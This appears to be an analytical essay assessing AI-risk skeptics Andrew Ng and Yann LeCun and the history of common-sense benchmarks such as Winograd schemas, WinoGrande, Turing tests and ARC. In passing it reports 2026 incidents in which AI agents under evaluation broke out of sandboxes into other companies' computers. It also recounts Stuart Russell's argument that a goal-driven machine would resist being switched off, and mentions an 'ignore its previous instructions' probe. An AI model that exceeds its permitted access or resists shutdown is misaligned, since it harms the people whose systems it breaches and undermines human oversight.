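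That May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. In *Existential Risk?*, another letter in *The Batch*, Ng wrote that he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction, but that he should keep an open mind because he respected some of the signatories. He promised to talk to people who were worried and to report back.

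Ng kept his promise and talked with Hinton in June. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports that they discussed the need for researchers to agree on the main dangers and on whether language models understand what they say. In December, Ng wrote in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that he had spoken with many of the leading people worried about AI risk, and added, "I just don't get it".

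The Senate statement is much more useful than the Mars remark for anyone trying to check his view, because it describes a path and puts numbers on it. For AI to take over and kill everyone within 100 years, Ng supposed, one of the world's top systems would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000). Other leading AI systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100). It would then have to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying the upper limits gives

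1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

Ng said the calculation was an illustration and that some of its assumptions were debatable. If each step were ten times as likely, the result would be a thousand times larger, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying is also correct only if each number is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If one system goes rogue because of a flaw in a training method that every company uses, the systems meant to stop it probably have the same flaw, and 1 in 100 is far too low for the second step. Changing that to 1 in 2 raises the result to 1 in 200,000, which still covers only one route to extinction.

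Ng supported his low figure for the first step with an experiment. He gave GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. GPT-4 never called the function in numerous attempts, and sometimes proposed a publicity campaign instead. He concluded that current models know they should obey the law and avoid harm. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI systems under evaluation broke into other companies' computers, count against that conclusion because they show that advanced models don't always stay within the law while pursuing a goal. They don't show that the first step has happened, since none of those systems was trying to hurt anyone.

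The statement also contains an explicit trigger for concern about a different danger, AI-made bioweapons. Ng wrote that an early warning would come when drug companies could create numerous cures quickly and cheaply, since well-funded companies would probably manage this before terrorists could make weapons. He didn't say how many cures there would have to be, or how cheap. The warning could also come late, because a drug company has to show in years of trials that its product is safe and works, and someone making a weapon does not.

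Ng opposes regulation partly because he thinks the risk is low. He told the senators that regulating AI models by size makes as much sense as regulating electric motors by horsepower, and that governments should regulate applications such as medical devices. He accused large companies of stoking fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He had made a similar charge in October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023). Hinton replied publicly that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat.

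His recent statements are similar. In December 2025 he called AI "limited" and said it wouldn't replace people soon, in a story reprinted as *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited'* (2025). In March 2026 he said true AGI was still decades away, according to Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). Later that month, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction but deeply disagreed with them.

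In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction that spread widely online. According to another Fortune report, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed the warning and put the risk above 10 percent within a decade. That is at least a million times Ng's 2023 figure, which covered a period ten times as long. Ng told Bloomberg TV that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them to gain publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that the wave of posts after the resignation came from people imitating one another, with no sign of a coordinated campaign.

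Of the five possible responses to a met condition, Ng's is closest to falling back on a reason he gave earlier. He said in the first interview, in February 2015, that he saw no path from existing software to evil AI, and he has said so ever since. He can't have moved the goalposts on "landing", because he never said what would count as landing. His later statements about extinction don't mention the shortage of labeled data, the one specific limit in the Quora answer that AI has clearly overcome.

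## Yann LeCun's house cat

Yann LeCun, who joined Ng in opposing the six-month pause, compares AI with animals. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks.

LeCun made his best-known remark in May 2024, while he was still at Meta. Jan Leike had just resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, and wrote that the problem was urgent. LeCun replied on X that people should first have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for anything smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes the reply, along with his comment to the *Wall Street Journal* that worries about AI threatening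 humanity are "complete B.S."

### What would count as a hint of a design

LeCun's remark implies that controlling superhuman AI isn't urgent because nobody has such a design, and that it would become urgent once someone did. This condition would take very little to meet, since it doesn't require a machine as clever as a cat, or even finished plans for one.

Read literally, the condition requires only the beginning of a hint of a design, and LeCun may have met it himself before he stated it. In 2022 he published a long proposal for a machine with a memory, a planner and a "world model", an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what the machine's own actions would cause. In March 2024, seven weeks before the post, LeCun (2024) showed a Harvard audience slides listing what such a machine needs and presenting an architecture meant to provide it.

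He was surely exaggerating for effect, and he made a better argument in the rest of the post. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on the safety of transatlantic jets. On this view, safety work needs an existing design. Engineers could hardly make jets safe before anyone had invented the jet engine, and afterwards they did it through decades of careful refinement. But aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes, and nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

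LeCun wrote that AI would need years to become as smart as a cat and more years to become as smart as a person. But in a January 2022 podcast interview, he had said that whatever separates people from other animals "cannot be that complicated", since it evolved within the last million years and involves under 1 percent of the genome. If he is right, most of the difficulty lies in reaching cat-level AI, and anyone who waits for that before starting safety work will have less time than his written forecast suggests.

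### Rats, dogs and ten-year-olds

LeCun has several times changed the animal he compares AI to. In 2017 he told The Verge that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. In January 2022 he said the best systems had less common sense than a house cat, which has about 800 million neurons. In June 2023 he used a dog for the comparison. Citi Newsroom reports him saying that AI could pass the bar exam but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports that he said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody could reproduce the intelligence of a cat or a rat.

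LeCun's complaint stayed the same as he changed animals, and the animals got neither steadily harder nor steadily easier to match, so the changes don't amount to moving the goalposts. He credits cats with a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and an ability to plan. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* reports a *Financial Times* interview from the same month as the cat post, in which he says language models lack the same four abilities. There he specifies hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into smaller goals. A traveler planning a trip to Paris, for example, first works out how to reach the airport.

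The ten-year-old comparison is a separate test because it involves loading a dishwasher, which cats can't do. A machine could be smarter than a cat and still fail that test.

LeCun did connect the comparison to risk. *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), an *Observer* article from three months before the post, reports that he thinks the fear of powerful AI is largely imaginary because AI has not reached even the level of a cat.

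### The object on the table

In the January 2022 interview, LeCun also made a prediction that anyone could check. He said people know that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but he believed that no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never going to learn about this".

ChatGPT came out ten months later. Its first version had learned from text alone, and it answered correctly when users asked about the table. *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) reports that it could also handle similar questions. In one, a vase stands in the middle of a table one meter across, and ChatGPT works out that pushing it 51 centimeters in any direction would send it over the edge. It also says that a metal vase might survive the fall with a few dents.

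*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) gives GPT-4 a harder puzzle. Someone puts an ice cube in a glass of water, puts the glass in a box and carries the box to the living room. There they take out the glass, pour its contents on the floor, put the glass back in the box and carry the box to the kitchen. GPT-4 answered that the ice cube was on the living room floor and would probably be a puddle there in twenty minutes.

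LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if a text states it. People rarely write that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but they often write about trays, trolleys and spilled coffee. A model has to learn some of the regularities behind such sentences to predict them well.

LeCun has since disputed that correct answers show understanding. In a 2025 podcast interview, the host recalled that ChatGPT had once wrongly described what happens when someone holding a sheet of paper in both hands lets go with one, but now answered correctly. LeCun said OpenAI had quite possibly fed it the question and the answer. He argued that developers can fix the answer to any particular question this way, but can never cover every question because there are infinitely many.

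This is an objection about contamination, which does happen, but LeCun offered no evidence of it here. Stored answers also can't explain success on situations that a model has never seen. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then retrained it on data with a quarter of the possible games removed and tested it on the full range. It still made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent before. The result shows that such models can do more than look up stored answers, but Othello is a small game with exact rules, so it doesn't show how well they understand physical settings such as kitchens.

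No number of correct answers could refute the claim that there will always be another question the model gets wrong, so that claim is harder to answer. A fairer test would be to write new questions and count how many the model gets wrong.

LeCun also has an argument from quantity. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) of roughly three bytes each, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

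text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

So a small child has seen as much data as the model has read. That is a good reason to train machines on video, but counting raw bytes overstates how much the child learns, because one second of looking at a room is much like the next. The comparison doesn't make the prediction about the table right, since that problem requires far less than a child's knowledge.

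### Testing the four abilities

There is no agreed test for being smarter than a cat, and cats do unevenly on the tests that exist. In a 2016 Japanese study, cats looked longer when a container rattled but nothing fell out, which suggests they expected an object. But when a 2009 British study gave cats two parallel strings, only one with food on the end, none reliably pulled the right one. The Animal-AI project in Cambridge has recreated experiments from animal research in a virtual arena for machines. In 2024, language models controlling the animal in that arena did worse than human children.

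The usual test of whether a system has a model of the physical world comes from research on infants. Researchers show the system a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen, and it passes if it rates the impossible one as more surprising. Guessing scores 50 percent. In early 2025, LeCun and his colleagues at Meta reported that their video model V-JEPA scored 98 percent on one such test, while leading models that combine language with images scored close to chance. Meta then released a harder version, on which most systems, including its own, did little better than chance and people were almost perfect. When a Google DeepMind team had video generators continue films of real experiments, the best scored under 30, where 100 means matching the real event as closely as a second filming would.

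Some failures come from the wording of the test. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) showed eight models pictures of 19 objects and asked what a robot should do with each. GPT-5 chose correctly 47 percent of the time, worse than a program that always answered "pull". The models almost never suggested pushing. Their answers for the camera, for example, were about picking it up, while the researchers meant its button. When the question named the part, GPT-5 scored 95 percent.

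The closest test of cat-like physical behavior is *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 drove a small robot with orders to knock over a toy penguin. After hitting the penguin, the model backed the robot up to see whether the penguin had fallen, and hit it again if it hadn't. It could also work out where an object was after the robot's own movement took the object out of view. It sometimes approached in needless spirals or mistook another object for its target. The study was short and covered only one model.

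Housework is harder for robots. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence took robots trained on data from about a hundred homes and had them tidy kitchens and bedrooms in new ones. The robots often succeeded, though the company said they still made many mistakes. At the end of 2025, the winners of a Stanford contest with 50 simulated household tasks scored 26 percent, including partial credit. A cat can't do these chores, but it can cross an unfamiliar, cluttered kitchen and jump onto the counter on its first try.

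**Memory.** Language models keep track of long tasks mostly by writing notes to themselves. In a 2025 test called Vending-Bench, models ran a simulated vending machine for months, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, and the one human who tried it finished with $844. But every model had some runs in which it forgot orders or misread a delivery date and never recovered. The same year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game *Pokémon Blue* after 813 hours of play. LeCun wants memory built into the system itself, and someone who agrees could refuse to count notes as memory. But judged by the work they complete, these systems remember more than he acknowledged.

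In a standard planning test, a model must find the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of these puzzles, but 52.8 percent when researchers replaced the familiar words with misleading ones. By late 2025, GPT-5 could solve about as many formal planning problems as a leading conventional planning program, though it still solved fewer when the wording was disguised.

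On reasoning, LeCun now grants that AI can prove mathematical theorems. Machines far exceed any cat at mathematics, programming and writing plans, and by 2026 they had at least part of each of the four abilities. Cats are still much better at moving through unfamiliar places and at learning to do so from little experience. There is therefore no clear answer to whether machines have reached a cat's overall level of intelligence.

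### World models after Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to build world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considers large language models a dead end.

His approach starts from the observation that nobody can predict the exact shape of a spill, though anyone can predict that a tipped cup will spill. A video generator has to guess every pixel. LeCun's systems first compress what they see into an abstract description and then make their predictions about the description. If x is the scene now, a an action and y the scene afterwards, training makes

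Predict(Encode(x), a) as close as possible to Encode(y).

The system can then plan by trying out actions in its model and choosing those whose predicted result is nearest to its goal. His former group at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts in laboratories that were new to it. This is real progress towards the intelligence of a house cat, and it makes it harder to maintain that there is "no hint of a design".

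### Safe objectives, with and without the cat

LeCun has another reason for discounting risk, which predates the cat post. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people's desire to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, and that nobody needs to build it into machines. In a public debate on Facebook that autumn, Stuart Russell replied that a machine told to fetch coffee would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be extraordinarily stupid not to add safeguards to the machine's objective.

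His later designs show what he means. The machine chooses the actions with the lowest

task cost + guardrail cost,

where the guardrail cost is high for any plan that the world model expects to cause harm. A kitchen robot, for instance, would reject a quick route that swings a knife past someone's face. Because the machine checks every plan in this way before acting, LeCun calls it safe by design. The guardrails work only if the world model foresees the harm and the engineers thought to penalize it, and Russell's main complaint is that people can't list everything they care about. No one has yet tried the method on a system clever enough to look for gaps.

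LeCun's argument that AI can be made safe by design doesn't depend on the house cat comparison, since it is meant to hold even for machines smarter than people. But it covers only machines built to his design. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted safety by design with safety by fine-tuning, and said language models have only the latter. He reassured people about language models mainly by claiming that they were too limited to be dangerous, and he used the cat comparison to support that claim.

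OpenAI agents carried out one of the break-ins of summer 2026, at the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun's guardrails don't cover systems of this kind, and the agents didn't need a cat's grasp of the physical world to break in. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents and wasn't worried "at all" about extinction. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. AI risk proponents would accept much of that description, since the danger they warn about doesn't depend on AI disobeying instructions.

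At a meeting in Seoul on October 12, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ, LeCun said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks from agents. He added that robots still couldn't do many chores that ten-year-olds manage without training. He had made both arguments before, the first in his 2024 jet comparison and the second in 2023. In March 2024, he also said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that control of AI by a few companies was a much bigger danger than everything else. That concern doesn't depend on how intelligent the machines are.

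## Tests of common sense and language understanding

LeCun posed a single question about an object on a table, while other researchers built tests of common sense or published lists of questions that a particular model had got wrong. Later models passed most of them, and the critics had to decide whether the machines had common sense or the tests were bad.

### How a Winograd schema works

The best-known of these tests is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the Toronto computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, set it out in full a year later. They wanted a replacement for the Turing test that a machine couldn't pass with jokes and evasions. Each item is a pair of sentences:

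- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. People see this at once because they know an object must be smaller than a container to fit inside it. The sentences are otherwise identical, so any clue in the shared words points to the same answer both times. A program that always picks the first noun, or the one nearest the pronoun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program averages 50 percent.

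The changed word could still give the answer away. A program could work out who "they" are in "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" just from the fact that "pregnant" often appears near "women". Levesque and his co-authors ruled out pairs like that. They expected a huge collection of text to be little help with the remaining pairs, and called the test "Google-proof" as long as nobody had posted the answers on the web. Their hardest example came from Terry Winograd, and they named the test after him. In one version, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated it. Levesque and his co-authors thought it "wildly implausible" that word statistics could switch the answer from the councillors to the demonstrators. They believed a machine would have to use background knowledge, and they were content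 to call that thinking.

### The scores

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the results. Guessing scores about 50 percent.

| Date | Who took the test | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six contest entries | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 273 Winograd sentences | 70.7% |
| Late 2019 | RoBERTa, after practice on similar sentences | 273 Winograd sentences | 90.1% |
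| 2020 | GPT-3, without such practice | 273 Winograd sentences | 88.3% |
| Various | People, in most studies | Several sets | 92–96% |

The contest's qualifying round used ordinary sentences, mostly from books, and no entry did well enough to make the second round worthwhile. Three years later, machines scored close to humans.

GPT-3 answered about 241 of the 273 sentences correctly, and word association explains little of this score. Researchers found that word association could solve 37 of the sentences, such as one in which a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Even if GPT-3 solved all 37 that way, it also answered about 204 of the other 236 correctly, or 86 percent.

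Contamination is a more serious worry, because Davis had put the schemas on the web in 2011. OpenAI found 132 of them in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format. On the items that OpenAI found to be clean, GPT-3's score was less than 3 percent lower. Another set took its test sentences from an unreleased collection. RoBERTa scored 89 percent on that set in June 2019, compared with 96 percent for people, so leaked answers can't be the main explanation either.

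A third possibility is that the sentences contain patterns too subtle for their writers to notice. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such patterns. They paid online workers to write about 77,000 problems and kept the roughly 53,000 that other workers found clear and couldn't solve by word association alone. They set aside 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa, which then converted each remaining problem into a list of numbers. Next, they trained 64 very simple programs on random samples of these lists. They discarded any problem that the programs could usually answer, because it probably contained a giveaway. One discarded problem was about a monkey that loved the balls but ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". A program could solve it by matching "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved.

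The new test, WinoGrande, kept about 12,000 problems. People scored 94 percent on it and the best model scored 79.1 percent, which suggested that the old scores had overstated the models' ability. By 2021, a model with extra training had reached 91.3 percent. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent in 2023 after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). *WinoWhat* also paraphrased the WinoGrande problems, and the models it tested did noticeably worse on the paraphrased versions. Memorized answers explained little of the drop, so the models were probably relying on how the original sentences were built.

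### What the designers conceded

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* concluded that machines had largely overcome the challenge, but that this did not amount to common sense. Two of its co-authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to design the test, and a third, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is among the most prominent critics of language models. They had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate measure of common sense, and they concluded that it met only the first two aims. They said they had wrongly assumed that a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do.

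In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether they would really call a machine intelligent for passing. Kocijan and colleagues name five such critics and say all five were right.

Hofstadter predicted eight years before the machines passed that a pass would prove little, and he still says so. Davis and Morgenstern had argued in print that no such shortcut existed, but they retract that claim openly, so they are not moving the goalposts.

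Their claim that the machines still lacked common sense was less well supported. Part of their evidence was a study in which existing models did much worse under stricter conditions, but as they noted, it covered only models specially trained for the task, and GPT-3 had no such training. They also pointed out that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for the choice, but chatbots now routinely give such explanations.

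For future tests, they suggested having a machine read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. By late 2026 people used AI for both every day. The same paper warns that ChatGPT's abilities, "even if consistent", would not prove that it was intelligent, so they did not plan to treat passing the next test as decisive.

### Lists of blunders

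Marcus and Davis also searched for individual questions that made language models look foolish. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus had GPT-2 complete unfinished sentences. When the prompt said that someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also said that four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies in total. Marcus concluded that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that it was time to invest in other approaches.

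GPT-3 came out a few months later. A LessWrong user gave it Marcus's questions, after an introduction saying that the physicist Stephen Hawking would answer them, and reported in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* that it handled all of them well. Marcus and Davis wrote new questions and published an article about them, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review that August. In one example, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a passage in which a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it.

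OpenAI refused to give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran their tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 results. GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers to 16, although their separate article about the tests showed mainly failures.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, he counted five to seven passes on nine of the GPT-2 prompts, depending on how strictly he marked them, and four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. He also tried a similar question each time to check whether OpenAI had inserted the answers by hand, and concluded that it hadn't.

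Davis and Marcus pointed out in reply that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never decline. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they reran 80 of their prompts, including those that GPT-3 had passed. Its success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent. In 2020 it had correctly said that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more arrive, there are seven, but in the retest it said five.

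They marked strictly, though. One prompt described a diner with cold tomato soup and no spoon. GPT-3 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, but they failed the answer because it added that a fork would do. They also acknowledged that bizarre answers had become much rarer, which a count of passes and failures doesn't show.

GPT-4 was a much larger improvement. Soon after its release in March 2023, another LessWrong user gave it the 15 prompts from Alexander's post and reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that it got all 15 right. This test again covered only prompts that earlier models had failed.

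### Had someone fixed the answers?

By then the prompts were famous, and a commenter on the GPT-4 post strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on them. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had raised a similar suspicion a year earlier. It describes a question about a meaningless correlation that had once drawn rambling nonsense from GPT-3, but that a newer version gave the same sensible answer every time. OpenAI had paid contractors to write and grade sample answers for the newer version, and this training could produce such stock replies even if nobody had that question in mind.

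Marcus also raised the possibility in June 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, and noted that outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI kept its training data secret. After GPT-4 came out, he complained that this secrecy left people unable to explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures. He was right that outsiders couldn't rule contamination out, but that doesn't make it likely. Another commenter pointed out that the web pages about these prompts mostly contain GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that merely copied them would repeat the mistakes. The full list of prompts had also been online for nearly two years when Davis and Marcus found that GPT-3 still failed 40 percent of them.

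New questions are the best check. One commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny.

Marcus accepted that models had fixed many of his examples. He said the general problems remained, in areas such as physical and social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and that his criteria hadn't changed since he set them out in a 2019 book. He expected that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find lots of new failures. His position is consistent but very hard to prove wrong. Someone who spent a day looking could find plenty of failures even in a model that was right 99 times in 100, and Marcus didn't say how rare they would have to become. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, from June 2022, Davis described his own examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure".

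A LessWrong commenter argued that whole classes of question stay hard for models. If so, somebody should be able to write a test that models keep failing. SimpleBench, a set of about 200 trick questions about everyday situations, is one attempt. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 42 percent on it in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76 percent in late 2025. The nine people who tried it averaged about 84 percent. Users also keep finding individual questions that models get wrong. In February 2026, they shared one that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car, and several leading chatbots recommended walking.

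### Nonsense questions and an octopus

In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also answered that Egypt had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter reported these answers in an essay in *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*.

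*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* reported that GPT-3 could often tell silly questions from sensible ones if it was told beforehand to answer "yo be real" to any question that made no sense. Perhaps it had only been playing along with the silly ones before. Davis (2022) suspected that it was only separating common questions from unusual ones, in which case it would also dismiss unusual questions that have good answers. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reportedly answered Hofstadter's examples correctly without that instruction, though it still invented facts in reply to other questions.

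The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a more general argument in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which, without seeing what they refer to. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what she should do with only some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could give no useful advice, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

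"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. In its example, an octopus learns to imitate two people by intercepting their messages, but can't help when one of them asks how to fend off a bear with sticks. The paper printed GPT-2's useless replies to the same request. Later that year the writer Gwern Branwen gave it to GPT-3 and got some sensible replies, and any current chatbot will offer advice on bears. These replies refute the example but only part of the argument, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a language model has read many accounts of bear attacks and may be able to piece together good advice from them.

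Bender and Koller also held that when the octopus says something useful, the meaning comes from the islander who reads it. On that view, no reply could show understanding, however good it was, which makes the bear an odd choice of test. The view may still be defensible as a position in the philosophy of language.

### Turing tests

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an easier version in which each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time and real humans 67 percent of the time.

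A year later, the same researchers ran the full version (Jones and Bergen, 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*). They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and published their hypotheses in advance. Each judge had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen. A machine that judges can't tell from a person should be picked as the human about half the time. Over 1,023 games, judges picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, so they found it more convincing than the people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent, which shows that the judges weren't just guessing.

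The models got those high scores when instructed to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With only a short instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38 percent. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only with the short instruction, scored 21 percent.

Judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. They more often explained their verdicts by the witness's style than by its knowledge. The judges who did best said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions. Passing this test therefore shows skill at imitation but is much weaker evidence of reasoning.

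Levesque and colleagues objected in 2012 that Turing tests reward deception, and that the five minutes allowed in one well-known contest were not nearly enough to get past small talk. Someone who raises this objection only now is easier to suspect of making excuses. Etzioni's position is more awkward because he expected human-level AI to arrive before any machine passed the test. He can reply that he meant a harder version, like the one he described in 2020 that began with the SAT.

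### Understanding and danger

Almost none of these tests came with a claim about catastrophe. Etzioni tied a Winograd-style puzzle to the risk of AI taking over, but the Winograd Schema Challenge itself was designed to test whether machines think. The octopus paper was about meaning, though Bender has since dismissed fears of extinction as hype.

In June 2022, before he changed his mind about language models, Hofstadter mocked their answers but was already frightened by how powerful they might become. Marcus treated blunders as a reason for more worry. In March 2023, after GPT-4 failed questions about the third word or letter of a sentence, he wrote that he couldn't imagine how anyone would align a system that "cannot understand the word 'third'". Other users blamed the way such models read text, in chunks rather than letter by letter. Either way, a model that passes Marcus's tests removes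 one of his reasons for concern.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts both that AI will improve so much and that it is dangerous. Alexander's 2022 post predicted that each new model would avoid the blunders of the one before. Pinker replied in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that he doubted this, and that even if Alexander proved right, it wouldn't show that the models were approaching AGI. He turned out to be wrong about the prediction, but he can fairly rely on his reservation about AGI because he made it before GPT-4 passed.

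In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published that October, Alexander (2026) reminded Pinker of the trophies. By then an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander argued that Pinker had doubted further progress at each stage since 2019, and had no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. This is a strong reply to Pinker's forecasts, but it doesn't answer his other reason for not worrying, also from 2022, that an intelligent tool would have no desire to dominate anyone.

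## Abstraction puzzles: François Chollet's ARC tests

Machines had already passed the Winograd schema test when its designers concluded that passing didn't require common sense. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, tried to rule out such shortcuts in advance. In 2019 he published a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles to measure it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He and others have since released two harder versions. AI has beaten the original and the second version, but whether it has beaten the third depends on how testers run the models.

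### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing a new board game equally well, but one needed fifty practice games and the other fifty million. The program that needed fifty is more intelligent. Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks, and each task contributes roughly

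skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system or its developers prepared for. A program that looks up a stored answer scores almost nothing, because the generalization difficulty is close to zero for it.

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and then a new "before". The solver must work out the rule and draw the missing "after". In one puzzle, each "before" contains several small shapes and each "after" contains just one of them. A person comparing the pairs notices that the remaining shape is always the most common one, and so copies the most common shape from the new grid. The solver gets three attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an attempt fail.

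The puzzles use no words and no facts about the world. They require only ideas that Chollet thought people are born with or learn very early, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Memorization was supposed to be useless because each puzzle has its own rule, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. Chollet also kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't solve them and write the answers into a program.

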